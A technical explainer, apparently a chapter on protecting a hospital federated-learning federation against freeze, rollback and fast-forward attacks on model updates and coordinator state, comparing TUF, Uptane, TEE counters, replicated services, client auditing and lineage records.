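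The operator then withholds all new files and keeps serving version 41. By Tuesday at 7:00, the federation has published version 44. The version number offered matches the client's own, so the client stops without an error. This ends step 3 before the expiry check, so a programmer who implements only the listed steps could miss the freeze. But TUF also forbids clients from trusting an expired file, and the stored timestamp file expired at 6:00. The client should therefore also check the stored file's expiry before each use. This check can't distinguish an attack from a broken server, but the client can alert an engineer, who can phone the coordinator.

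Finally, an attacker offers a timestamp file with the number 9,223,372,036,854,775,806, one below the largest value that fits in a signed 64-bit integer. Without the timestamp key, the attacker can't sign the file, so the client rejects it. If the attacker has stolen the key, the file passes every check and the client stores the number. When version 45 arrives, the client rejects it as a rollback. The coordinator can't keep numbering from the attacker's value, because only one higher number is left.

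To recover, five hospitals sign a new root file that lists a new timestamp key. The client then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts version 45. An attacker can't use the deletion to serve old timestamp files, because those files are signed with the old key, which the client no longer trusts.

A federation can make such a jump harder. If it releases four versions a day, a client could refuse an increase of more than 1,000, although an attacker could still reach a high number in several steps. The version number could also be a time. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) includes both an expiry time and a sequence number that always increases in its description of an update for small devices, and a draft by Moran allows the sequence number to be a timestamp in universal time. A client with a correct clock can then reject any number later than the current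 time.

### Choosing expiry times

A short expiry time limits how long a freeze can last, but all clients stop sooner if the server fails. If a timestamp file is valid for $V$ hours and the coordinator signs a new one every $R$ hours, an attacker can freeze a client for up to $V$ hours without triggering a warning. If the server fails just before signing the next file, the clients' current file expires $V - R$ hours later.

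| Valid for ($V$) | New file every ($R$) | Longest freeze without a warning | Outage that clients can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours (1 round) | 4 hours |
| 18 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours (3 rounds) | 12 hours |
| 72 hours | 6 hours | 72 hours (12 rounds) | 66 hours |

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* recommends renewing timestamps two to three times as often as necessary and sending an alert after every failure, so that nothing stops working until several alerts have gone unanswered. The 18-hour setting follows this advice and suits a federation with someone on call. If a university server fails at 18:00 on Friday and nobody repairs it until 8:00 on Monday, the outage lasts 62 hours, and only the 72-hour setting is long enough.

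The longer expiry setting is less risky than it may look for hospitals that train, because a hospital stuck on an old model sends an update that lists the wrong base model, and the coordinator rejects it, usually within one round. A clinic that only uses the model sends no updates, so only the expiry date protects it. Expiry also doesn't stop a dishonest coordinator, which can keep signing fresh timestamp files for an old snapshot. Hospitals can detect this only by comparing the hashes of their models.

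A mobile screening unit might be offline for three months. If the federation made every timestamp file valid for 90 days to accommodate it, an attacker could keep a hospital on an old model for the whole training run, since 200 rounds at six-hour intervals take only 50 days.

The unit doesn't need such a long validity period to catch up. When it reconnects, it downloads a fresh timestamp file and ignores the old one's expiry. It also fetches every root file it missed, and only the last of these has to be unexpired. The federation must keep all of these root files available.

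The hospitals can separately limit how long the unit may use its installed model in the meantime by putting a "use until" date in the signed *release.json* file, for instance 100 days after publication. The unit can then work throughout its trip, but if the hospitals discover a backdoor the day after it leaves, the unit will keep using the faulty model for three months. They should also decide in advance what happens when the date passes. Sigstore points out that users often ignore warnings and that there is often no good option once a timestamp has expired.

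Expiry dates only work if the client knows the time. The Update Framework (TUF) lists wrong clocks as an open question. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) found a freeze attack that exploits this problem in Uptane, an adaptation of TUF for vehicles. Many car components have no accurate clock and rely on messages from a time server. An attacker who blocks those messages can keep serving the same files, because the component's time doesn't advance and the files never expire. Uptane's guidance told components in one place to continue with the old time and in another to stop. A federation's client should stop accepting models if it can't get the time from a source it trusts. It should also store the latest time it has seen, so that it can detect if someone sets the clock back.

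### Where the client stores its highest version

A TUF client saves its latest metadata files, including their version numbers, to permanent storage. Reinstalling the software usually deletes these files, so the client has nothing to compare with the first timestamp file it sees and accepts any that is validly signed and unexpired. An attacker could then roll the client back by about three versions if timestamp files are valid for 18 hours, or to any version from the training if they are valid for 90 days.

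The root file is a greater risk, because its expiry date may be a year away. Suppose an engineer reinstalls the client from a package made before the hospitals replaced a stolen timestamp key. If an attacker withholds the newer root files, the client will trust the stolen key until the old root file expires. The engineer should get a current package and confirm the root file's hash by telephone. Uptane's standard requires manufacturers, when they make or install a component, to give it sufficiently recent metadata and the time.

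Restoring a backup has a similar effect. If a hospital restores Friday's disk image on Monday, the stored version number may fall from 41 to 29, and the client will accept version 30 again if its metadata is still valid. An intruder with access to the backup system could do this on purpose. If hospitals exchange signed model hashes every round, the restored client can wait for messages from five hospitals before it accepts a model, since those messages contain the round number.

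A *hardware counter* lets the client detect the restored backup by itself. Many computers have a security chip with a counter that can only go up. Each time the client saves its metadata, it increments the counter and writes the new value in the saved file, protected by a key in the chip. If the file contains 29 and the counter stands at 41, the file is out of date, and the client requests the current version from the other hospitals.

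The counter should count saves rather than hold the model's version number. Otherwise, a fast-forward attack could raise it to a value that nobody can lower. If the counter goes up by one with each save, deleting a false version number only adds one to it.

A client can't use a counter to learn of versions it has never received, and the counter doesn't carry over when the hospital replaces the machine. It also doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the client software and can skip the check. A coordinator that runs in a TEE is vulnerable to rollback too, because the server's operator can feed it an earlier copy of its saved data. *DIST-FL* (2026) includes this attack in its threat model.

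### How Uptane and tough got the details wrong

Uptane's standard requires every metadata file to have a version number but only recommends that publishers increase the number when they change the file. It also recommends, but doesn't require, a release counter, which numbers the software itself. Lorch and colleagues used automated tools to search for attacks on Uptane, including versions without such optional features.

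They found that leaving out both numbers lets an attacker without signing keys carry out a rollback. The attacker intercepts the connection and replays an old targets file. Its version number equals the current one because the publisher never raised it, and Uptane accepts equal numbers. There is no release counter, so the client skips that comparison. The attacker gets past the expiry date by blocking the time messages. With both numbers in place, the rollback attacks they found required stolen keys.

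The attack works on components that lack the computing power to check more than the targets file. Developers of a phone app might also check only that file, to save effort. A coordinator could also repeat the publisher's mistake of reusing a version number, for example by correcting a setting in round 40 and publishing the result as round 40 again. Even a small change needs a new number.

The TUF client library tough, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applied the right rules in the wrong order. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-76g3-38jv-wxh4* (2025), explains that tough stored a new timestamp file before checking whether the snapshot number in it had gone down. Suppose the client holds version 41 and receives a validly signed timestamp file with the number 60 that points to snapshot 37. It correctly rejects the rollback, but it has already stored the 60. It then rejects the genuine timestamp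 file 42 because 42 is lower than 60. The failed rollback thus becomes a fast-forward attack, and according to OSV's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025), updates fail until someone clears the stored files.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs a signed timestamp file and so must first steal the timestamp key. But TUF's design assumes that this key is the easiest to steal, because it is always online. A project that tests whether TUF clients follow the specification discovered the flaw, and version 0.20.0 fixed it. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) lists three related flaws. One of them, incomplete rollback detection for delegated roles, could have affected the hospitals' design, in which delegated keys sign every training round. In April 2026, AWS's *Issues in tough library and tuftool CLI utility* reported further flaws and advised users to install version 0.22.0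 or later.

Another library, go-tuf, had the same flaw earlier. According to a record by AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, go-tuf stored timestamp and snapshot files before it had finished checking them. It also compared the version numbers of new files with zero instead of with the stored numbers, so every file passed the version check.

A test that only offers the client an old model would have missed the flaw in `tough`, because the client did refuse the old model. A federation should also test whether its client accepts the next genuine version after each rejected attack and still refuses old versions after a restart.

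### Publishing a reversion

Suppose the hospitals find a backdoor in versions 52 to 60 and decide to return to version 51 (a later section covers how to choose the version). Their clients have stored the number 60 and will refuse 51. The hospitals shouldn't add an option that lets clients accept a lower number, because an attacker would try to trigger it.

Instead, they publish the old weights as version 61. The coordinator copies the weights file from version 51 without changing it and writes a new *release.json*:

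```
version:            61
weights from:       51
withdrawn versions: 52-60
reason:             backdoor found
```

As with any release, the hospitals sign a new targets file, and the coordinator signs new snapshot and timestamp files, each with a higher version number than before. A client accepts the model under the ordinary rules because 61 is higher than 60. If it still has the weights file from version 51, the hashes match and it doesn't need to download the 100 MB again.

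The new number also helps the coordinator reject a replay of the harmful update from round 52. A client trained that update from version 51, and it contains version 51's root hash. Version 61 has the same weights but a different root hash, because *release.json* has changed.

A dishonest coordinator could use the same method to pass off an old model as a new one. Clients can guard against this by storing the hash of every weights file, which takes 6.4 kB for 200 versions. If a hash appears a second time, the client accepts the release only with a reversion notice that five hospitals have signed with their offline keys. The coordinator could avoid an exact match by changing a single weight, but it would still need five hospitals to sign the release, and they could test the model first.

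Publishing version 61 doesn't invalidate the signatures on versions 52 to 60, so a newly installed client could still accept version 60 until that version's timestamp file expires. The hospitals can prevent this sooner by replacing the timestamp key, but an attacker who controls the client's connection can also withhold the new root file. Offline clients also keep the faulty model. Hospitals that train the model confirm the change in their next signed update, which contains the hash of version 61. Clinics that only use the model should send a signed confirmation, so that the coordinator can phone those that haven't switched.

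## Preventing the coordinator's own state from being rolled back

Clients can check the version number of a model, but they never see most of what the coordinator stores. Suppose the coordinator crashes in round 150 and restarts from saved data. If the storage operator returns the data from round 40, the coordinator resumes from there with no record of the last 110 rounds.

This saved data, the coordinator's *state*, includes:

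- the current round number and the nonces that clients have already used
- the participation history, which shows who took part in which round
- the privacy budget, a limit on how much the published models may reveal about any one client
- the random noise that the coordinator added to earlier results

If a rollback restores the old round number and nonces, the coordinator accepts hospital 3's update from round 40 a second time, because its signature, round and nonce all pass the checks. The damage is worse if the coordinator loses its record of the privacy budget, the participants or the noise, because an attacker can then work out individual updates from results that were meant to hide them.

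### How a repeated round exposes an update

A model can reveal something about the data behind it, even to people who see only the finished weights. *Differential privacy* puts a limit on this. The coordinator caps the size of each update and adds random noise to the sum. A training process $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta$$

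for every set of results $T$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one client's contribution, which $D'$ replaces with zeros. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with hospital 3's data as without it, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$.

Every release uses up some of the privacy budget, and in the simplest accounting the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. If an attacker keeps restoring the old state and runs a round with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a hundred times, the total can reach $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows a ratio of about 22,000, while the coordinator's record still shows 0.1.

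Suppose hospital 3's update is the number 5, and the attacker controls all other participants in the round and has them send 0. The coordinator adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, so a single result, such as 13, reveals little about hospital 3's update. But if the attacker replays the hospital's signed update 100 times and the coordinator draws fresh noise each time, the average of the results will usually be within 1 or 2 of 5.

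Reusing the same noise makes the attack easier. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes an attacker who repeats a round with the same noise but different participants. If hospital 3's update is 5 and the noise is 8, the first round gives 13. The attacker then restores the coordinator's earlier state and repeats the round with only its own updates, all zeros, which gives 8. Subtracting 8 from 13 reveals hospital 3's exact update without contacting the hospital again.

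With some training methods, repeating even a later round can expose an update from an earlier one. In DP-FTRL, which Google uses for its keyboard models, the noise in each round partly cancels noise from earlier rounds. This makes the model more accurate for the same privacy budget, but the coordinator has to store the earlier noise. In a simplified version, round 1 has noise $z_1$ and round 2 has $z_2 - z_1/2$. Hospital 3 takes part only in round 1, and the result is again 13. The attacker then repeats round 2 400 times, with its own zeros as the only updates and a fresh $z_2$ each time. The average result is close to $-z_1/2 = -4$, so $z_1$ is about 8 and hospital 3's update is about $13 - 8 = 5$.

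### Why a TEE does not solve this alone

If the coordinator runs in a TEE, the server's administrator can't read the noise or change the program. But a restart erases the TEE's memory, so the program has to save its state to an ordinary disk. It first *seals* the state by encrypting it with a key that only the same program can obtain from the processor, and by adding a check that detects changes.

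Sealing does not show whether a file is the latest one. An administrator can replace Friday's sealed file with Monday's, and the program will decrypt the older file without an error because it wrote that file. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a TEE's protection applies only while the program is running. *Chimera* (2026) confirms that current TEEs don't guarantee that a program resumes in the state it was in before an interruption.

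*ROTE* (Matetic et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a bank account. A customer with 300 in the account pays out 100 and then 200. If an attacker restarts the program with the file saved before those payments, the customer can spend the 300 again. An attacker can overspend a privacy budget in the same way.

The administrator can also *fork* the state by starting two copies of the program from the same file. Each copy then continues with its own plausible history, and together they produce the two results that the attacker needs to subtract. This requires no crash or restored backup.

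### Doing without saved state

The simplest remedy is never to save the state. An attacker then has no old file to restore, but a crash ends the training. If the eight hospitals train one round every six hours and the server fails in round 190, they lose more than 47 days of work.

Takagi and Hasegawa point out that this does not fully protect the clients either. A dishonest server can tell the clients that it has crashed while the program keeps running. The server can then complete the remaining rounds with clients it controls and learn more about the earlier noise. Since honest clients can't tell a real crash from a false one, they have to calculate their privacy loss for the worst case.

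### Hardware counters

The coordinator's program can use a hardware counter to detect an old saved state, as a client can for its saved metadata. The program must also handle a power failure that occurs after it increments the counter but before it saves the file. The counter might then be at 42 while the newest file is at 41, and an honest coordinator would reject its own latest state.

Matetic and colleagues tested the counters that Intel provided for SGX, its TEE for individual programs. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days. Neither the delay nor the wear would matter much for the eight hospitals. Even if their coordinator saved its state after each of the 1,600 updates, the increments would take less than seven minutes in total.

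The security problems matter more for such a federation. Reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters. According to Takagi and Hasegawa, recent versions of SGX no longer have them. A program could use the counter in a separate security chip (TPM) instead, but it can't easily verify that the chip it is using is in its own machine. In a *cuckoo attack*, the server's operator redirects the program to a chip they control in another machine.

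A counter also ties the coordinator to one machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system that transfers the counter value along with the program and stops if the new machine doesn't load it correctly.

### Replicated services

ROTE replaces the counter chip with a group of machines. When a program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to TEEs on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it requests the latest value from them and compares it with the one in its saved state.

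The size of the group follows from the same overlap rule as for releases that several members sign. If up to $u$ of the $n$ machines are unreachable, the $n - u$ that stored a value and the $n - u$ that answer after a restart have at least $n - 2u$ in common. That must be more than the number $f$ of compromised machines, so the smallest sufficient group is

$$n = f + 2u + 1.$$

With one machine at each of the eight hospitals, the group can tolerate one compromised machine and three that are offline, or three compromised and two offline. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds or more between distant sites, which is negligible in a round that lasts hours. An attacker could bypass the protection by resetting the whole group to its initial state, but that would erase the entire history.

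Nimble and the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) also depend on several TEEs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that trusted code in the TEEs maintains the latest state of a log, so users don't need outside parties to check the operator. Takagi and Hasegawa object that such services can't recover securely if most of their machines crash at once. These services also require more code than a single TEE with a counter, which leaves more room for mistakes.

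The table compares these remedies with Takagi and Hasegawa's own design, in which clients audit the state.

| Remedy | Does it stop an old state from passing as current? | Can training resume after a crash? | What clients have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed state alone | No | Yes | The TEE and whoever runs the storage |
| No saved state | Yes, but the server can fake a crash | No | The TEE |
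| Hardware counter | Yes, if the program reaches the right counter | Yes, on the same machine | The TEE and the counter chip |
| Replicated service (ROTE, Nimble) | Yes | Yes, unless too many machines fail at once | TEEs on several machines |
| Client auditing | Yes, with a very small chance of failure | Yes | One TEE and most of the clients |

Sometimes a coordinator has a good reason to return to an earlier state, for instance if a faulty program has corrupted its database. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents Rebound, a framework that blocks malicious rollbacks but allows those that an agreed policy authorises. A federation's policy should not let anyone roll back the privacy budget or the list of used noise, because even if the hospitals return to an earlier model, they can't take back the information that later models have already revealed.

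### Clients that audit the coordinator's state

Takagi and Hasegawa designed their system for large fleets of phones. A program in a TEE runs each round, and randomly chosen clients confirm that it has started from the latest state.

The program seals only data that never changes, including the random seeds for the noise. Replacing this file with an older copy gains an attacker nothing, because the copies are identical. The changing part of the state goes into a chain of records, which the server can keep on an ordinary disk. The record for each round lists the participants and the next round's auditors, and contains the hash of the previous record. A round then works as follows:

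1. The server starts a new copy of the program and gives it the chain and a proposed list of participants.
2. The program checks the chain and the participation rules, and sends the current auditors an attestation that contains the hash of the latest record.
3. Each auditor verifies the attestation. If it has never approved a round based on that record before, it signs.
4. Once the program has enough signatures, it creates a new record that names the next auditors. Only then does it combine the updates and release the result.

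If the server goes back to the chain from round 40, the program requests approval from that round's auditors. The honest auditors have already signed once for that record, so they refuse. An attacker who starts two copies of the program at the same time has the same problem, because each honest auditor will approve only one.

Corrupted auditors can sign twice, so the program picks the auditors at random from a large list of available clients. The system fails only if it happens to pick too many corrupted ones. Let $m$ be the number of auditors, $\tau$ the number of signatures required and $a$ the number of corrupted auditors. By the overlap rule, any two groups of $\tau$ signers share at least $2\tau - m$ auditors, who would all have to sign twice. The attack is therefore possible if

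$$a \ge 2\tau - m.$$

Of $n$ clients, let a share $\gamma$ be corrupted and a share $\kappa$ be available. In the worst case, every corrupted client is on the list of $\kappa n$ candidates. The probability of picking too many of them in one round is

$$p = \sum_{a = 2\tau - m}^{m} \frac{\binom{\gamma n}{a}\binom{(\kappa - \gamma) n}{m - a}}{\binom{\kappa n}{m}},$$

and the probability that this happens at least once in $R$ rounds is $1 - (1 - p)^R$. Takagi and Hasegawa start their sum at $2\tau - m + 1$. That leaves out the case in which the honest auditors split evenly and both copies get exactly $\tau$ signatures.

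For 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds, with 10% of clients corrupted and 10% dropping out, they recommend 129 auditors per round. If 86 of them must sign, an attacker needs at least 43 corrupted auditors, while a random selection contains about 13 on average. The probability of selecting enough corrupted auditors is $p \approx 5 \times 10^{-13}$ per round, or about 5 in a billion over the whole training. The chance that too many auditors drop out and hold up a round is far below one in a hundred million.

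The result depends heavily on how many clients are available. If only half are available, corrupted clients can make up 20% of the candidates. With the same 86 of 129 signatures, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 rounds then rises to about 93%. The federation would need many more auditors, as Takagi and Hasegawa also found.

The protocol adds little traffic for each phone. An auditor receives 5,038 bytes and returns 64, so an audit by 129 phones adds about 0.66 MB of traffic per round. Only about one phone in eight would have to audit during the 10,000 rounds. A client that contributes an update receives another 5,194 bytes and returns 144, not counting the update itself. Excluding the aggregation code and libraries, the program has about 700 lines, compared with 1,100 for ROTE and 2,300 for Nimble. Takagi and Hasegawa used an automated prover to verify a simplified version of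 the protocol with one honest auditor.

Getting the audit software onto the phones is the hard part. Checking an attestation is complicated, and a bug in the app could stop the training for everyone. An outside verification service could do this, but clients would then have to trust that service too. The design also requires all clients to approve the initial state, which could take a long time if many phones are switched off.

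A crash after the auditors have signed but before the program creates the new record is also a problem, because the auditors won't sign again. The program can choose the next auditors in advance and encrypt their names in the attestation, so that a replacement copy can finish the same record. But an attacker who stole the encryption key could read the names and crash the program repeatedly until it picked a favourable group. Takagi and Hasegawa describe an alternative that uses no secret key but needs two successive groups of auditors to be online.

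Eight hospitals don't need to select auditors at random, since all of them can audit every round, using the same signature threshold they use for releases.

### Google's system for keyboard models

The system that Daly and colleagues describe for Google's keyboard, Gboard, relies on a replicated key service. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains this service in detail. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, so the server-side programs control how often they use each person's data.

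Each upload is tied to an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may decrypt the data. For model training, the policy contains the complete Python training program and hashes of the software that runs it. The program can enforce a maximum privacy budget. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public transparency log. Outsiders can read the same entries and inspect the source code, but they may not see everything the operator supplies while the program runs.

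The key service runs on a group of TEEs that keep identical in-memory copies of a small database containing the decryption keys and the state of each training job. If an attacker restarts the whole group to erase the record of what a job has already released, the keys disappear too and nobody can decrypt the uploads. A simultaneous failure of all the machines would also erase the keys, and the phones would have to upload their data again.

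The service also prevents forks. A program may compute a result without changing the saved state, but it can release the result in readable form only if it updates the state in the same step. If two copies of the program start from the same state, the first to release a result changes the state, and the other can no longer release its own.

Daly and colleagues illustrate crash recovery with a training job of 1,000 rounds. The program publishes a model every 10 rounds and saves recovery data after every round. The TEE signs this data and encrypts it with a key tied to the access policy. When the program publishes the model from round 200, it also records in the key service which recovery data belongs to that release.

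Suppose the program last published a model after round 200 and crashes during round 206. A new copy may resume from the data saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. If it resumes from round 203, it repeats rounds 204 and 205, whose results nobody outside the TEE has seen. If it resumed from round 199, it would publish the round 200 model again, possibly with different noise, and anyone could compare the two versions. The program therefore refuses recovery data from before round 200.

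The key service also deletes keys after a set time, but Cheu and colleagues don't claim that outsiders can verify this, because the TEEs have no trusted clock. The service records the latest time it has seen and never moves back to an earlier one. If the operator sets the clock far into the past or future, new keys are expired or not yet valid, and phones stop uploading. Training has to finish before the keys expire. If they last 30 days and phones upload for six days before training starts, 24 days remain for training.

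Collecting the data first made training faster and more private. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used about a third of the privacy budget. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the number of corrections stayed about the same.

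So far, Google has trained models with up to 10 million weights this way, fewer than the 25 million in the hospital example. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment. Hospitals that are not allowed to let patient records leave the building, even encrypted, could still use a similar key service to protect their updates.

### What current TEEs cannot guarantee

All of these designs fail if an attacker can break the TEE itself. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against side channels such as timing, the length of encrypted data, and the order in which a program reads memory. Their guarantees also assume that the hardware manufacturer does not collude with the operator.

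An attack that only reads a TEE's memory may reveal updates or noise, but the auditors in Takagi and Hasegawa's design can still block a rollback if the program uses the recovery method that needs no secret key. An attack that changes what the program does can also defeat the audit. Researchers have carried out such attacks by manipulating a processor's voltage. Takagi and Hasegawa argue that renting a virtual machine from a cloud provider makes these attacks harder because the provider blocks access to the hardware, but this doesn't help if the provider is the attacker.

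An attacker who steals a processor's attestation key can make an ordinary program pass as one that runs in a TEE. Clients can require up-to-date security patches, but these don't always repair the damage. According to *Dstack* (2025), an SGX processor's root key can't be replaced, so if it leaks, the machine stays vulnerable even after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. The federation would have to remove that machine from its list of accepted hardware and move the coordinator to another one. Dstack makes the move easier by generating encryption keys in an independent service, so the new machine can still decrypt the saved data.

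## Deciding what a lineage record contains

A lineage record is for people who ask about the model later, whereas a coordinator needs its saved state to continue training and can discard most of it afterwards. Three years after training, a radiologist may notice that version 120 misses a certain kind of fracture, and an engineer will want to know how the federation made that version. By then, the people who ran the training may have changed jobs.

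To find out whether someone tampered with the training, the federation needs evidence from the training itself, because examining the model may not be enough. Rizzini and colleagues cite a 2022 result that an untrusted party can train a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

A federation can choose the fields by listing the questions that people are likely to ask.

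| Question about version 120 | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Which updates went into it, and how much did each count? | The sender, hash and sample count of each update, and its weight in the average |
| Whose update did the coordinator refuse, and why? | Every submission, including refused ones, with a reason and the version of the admission rules |
| Which code and settings ran? | Hashes of the training program, its settings and the aggregation program, plus library versions and random seeds |
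| Which scans did a hospital train on? | A hash of the hospital's list of scans, while the list itself stays at the hospital |
| Who approved the release, and on what evidence? | The approvers' signatures and the test results they had |

The hospitals' signed messages already contain much of this, so the coordinator only has to keep them. They don't yet include the hash of the scan list, but hospitals can add it before signing. All these fields are unverified claims by the hospitals and the coordinator, and a later section covers how to check them.

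### The transcript of a training run

Rizzini and colleagues model a training run as a *transcript*, a list of records that only grows. It starts with a setup record, which contains the initial model and the agreed specification: the model's architecture, the local training rule, the conditions for admitting an update, the aggregation rule and any privacy measures. The eight hospitals could add their public keys. Each round $t$ then adds

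$$\text{Round}_t = (\text{tag}_t,\ \text{Sub}_t,\ \text{Adm}_t,\ \text{Agg}_t,\ \text{Fin}_t).$$

- $\text{tag}_t$ identifies the round.
- $\text{Sub}_t$ lists the submissions. Each entry contains the client's number, a short reference to the update, such as its hash or a commitment, and details such as the sample count.
- $\text{Adm}_t$ lists the clients whose updates the coordinator admitted, and the policy it applied.
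- $\text{Agg}_t$ contains a reference to the combined result and the weights used.
- $\text{Fin}_t$ contains the finished global model or a commitment to it.

In this procedure, each client adds its own submission to the transcript, and the coordinator adds its lists after aggregation. If only the coordinator could write, it could leave hospital 3's update out of both $\text{Sub}_t$ and $\text{Adm}_t$, and the transcript would still look complete. George and colleagues leave this gap open in their proofs but suggest closing it with a public append-only log.

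A reader can find the refused updates by comparing $\text{Sub}_t$ with $\text{Adm}_t$, but under the model each federation decides whether to record why it refused them. The federation also has to record changes to the specification. If it lowers the learning rate in round 100, the setup record no longer describes the training, so each round's record should contain a hash of the current settings.

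If the coordinator runs in a TEE, the record should include the attestation and the certificates needed to check it. Rizzini and colleagues point out that manufacturers' certificate chains change, which complicates audits years later. Somebody also has to keep the source code that the attestation refers to.

### A complete record for round 120

Here is a record for one round of the eight-hospital example, in which the coordinator refused one update.

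```
LINEAGE RECORD 120
previous record    hash of record 119        71be 04c9 ...
setup record       hash                      3c1f 88a2 ...

ROUND
job                fracture model
base model         version 119, root hash    e1a4 5d20 ...
training program   hash, incl. settings      5c07 b3ee ...
open               14 March 2027, 06:00-11:00 UTC

SUBMISSIONS (signed messages attached)
hospital   update hash   scans    scan list hash   received
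1          a91c ...      12,000   07d2 ...         08:14
2          44f0 ...       9,000   c6e8 ...         08:52
3          d3b7 ...      20,000   19af ...         10:31
4          0e65 ...       8,000   b240 ...         07:47
5          f812 ...      10,000   5a9d ...         09:20
6          6bc3 ...       7,000   e07b ...         09:05
7          92da ...       8,000   3f16 ...         08:38
8          c05e ...       6,000   84cc ...         10:02

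ADMISSION
rules              version 3
admitted           1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8
refused            6: wrong context (base model is version 118)

AGGREGATION
rule               federated averaging over 73,000 scans
program            hash, incl. libraries     d90b 27f4 ...
result             hash of the weights       2a6e c183 ...

FINALISATION
release            version 120, root hash    b74d 90e5 ...
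test               94.1% correct on the shared test scans
approved by        hospitals 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 (signatures attached)
record signed by   coordinator
```

Hospital 6 trained from an outdated model, so the coordinator refused its update. The record still contains the update's hash, because the hash was in the signed message. Without hospital 6's 7,000 scans, hospital 3's share of the average rose from 25% to 27.4%. If version 120 performs badly on the kind of patients that only hospital 6 treats, the engineer can see from the record that the refused update may be the reason.

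Each record contains the hash of the previous one. If someone later changes the reason for refusing hospital 6, the hash of record 120 will no longer match the one stored in record 121. A coordinator could also rewrite all the later records, which the next section covers.

The model's *release.json* file can include the number of its lineage record but not the record's hash. The record contains the release's root hash, which is computed over *release.json*, so if the file included the record's hash, each hash would depend on the other and neither could be computed first.

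A round's record takes up about 70 kB when every message, approval and record has both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA-87 signature. The records for all 200 rounds take up about 14 MB, not counting the models and updates.

### Recording who was allowed to do what

The record of round 120 lists updates that reached the coordinator, but it doesn't show why the coordinator's server let a hospital download the model or submit an update. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, observe that such permissions are usually scattered across cloud settings and program code. These settings change over time, so nobody can later reconstruct why the system allowed a request.

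One proposed design has a gateway in front of the coordinator. Before training, an administrator at each organisation issues signed tokens that list what the holder may do in one training session, such as fetching the model, submitting an update or running an evaluation. The holder sends the token with each request and signs the request with its own key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

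For every request, allowed or denied, the gateway writes a decision record with these fields:

- the session, the requested operation and the time
- the decision and a reason code
- hashes of the token and the request
- the results of the signature and freshness checks
- an identifier that links the decision to the run's settings, metrics and saved models

Reason codes help an engineer distinguish a mistake from a possible attack. In one of Fenoglio and Treleaven's tests, a client requested an evaluation that its token didn't permit. In another, a request came with a valid token but a signature that was stale or from the wrong key. The gateway denied both requests with different codes. The first might result from an administrator's oversight, while the second could mean that someone has stolen a token.

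Their prototype uses Flower and a standard set of handwritten digits. A check took a median of 0.26 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding the time to write the log to disk. At that speed, checking one download and one submission per hospital in each of 200 rounds would take less than a second in total.

The gateway's log cannot replace the lineage record. It can show that hospital 3 had permission to submit an update in round 120, but not that the coordinator included the update in the average. By default, the log also has no protection against later changes, although Fenoglio and Treleaven say a federation could add that protection.

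A malicious client could use detailed reasons for rejecting an update to adjust its next one. The shared record can therefore give a general code, such as "outside limits", and the hash of a detailed report that only the coordinator and an auditor can read.

### How FL-Net links approvals to results

*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical research platform that records both the people and the software involved in a hospital's decision to take part. A researcher first asks the hospitals how many suitable patients they have, then defines a project with the variables and software to use. Each hospital reviews the request and can exclude individual patients. When training starts, the platform fixes the list of participating hospitals and leaves out any that agree later.

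Every change to a query, project or program creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. The record of a run links these versions to the hospitals' approvals and the results. If all the hospitals agree to publish the model, the platform can package it for other researchers and keep the link to the project that produced it.

FL-Net divides the record between the central platform and the hospitals. The platform stores the request, the project, any public results and the number of approved patients at each hospital, with a random identifier in place of the hospital's name. Each hospital keeps its own logs and results, and records every use of patient data so that it can find the runs that requested a particular patient's data.

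The platform also rounds patient counts. By default it reports counts below 100 as zero and rounds larger counts up, keeping two significant digits, so 5,555 becomes 5,600. This makes it harder to infer anything about one patient from small changes in the count. But federated averaging weights each update by its exact sample count. If a hospital trained on 20,400 scans and the record listed 21,000, an auditor who recomputed the average would get slightly different model weights and therefore a completely different hash. A federation that wants both patient privacy and a reproducible average can put the rounded count in the shared record and the exact count in the hospital's signed message, which only auditors can read.

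Süwer and colleagues compared 14 existing frameworks and judged that six, including Flower, made approvals, versions, participants and models fully traceable. Seven more, including FLARE and OpenFL, did so partly. Flower meets this standard without signatures on its clients' updates, so the standard doesn't require evidence that would hold up in a dispute.

FL-Net's own evaluation used public datasets and simulated hospitals on a shared server. The developers are now deploying it at ten hospitals in nine countries, which will be a better test of whether busy staff keep the approvals and records up to date.

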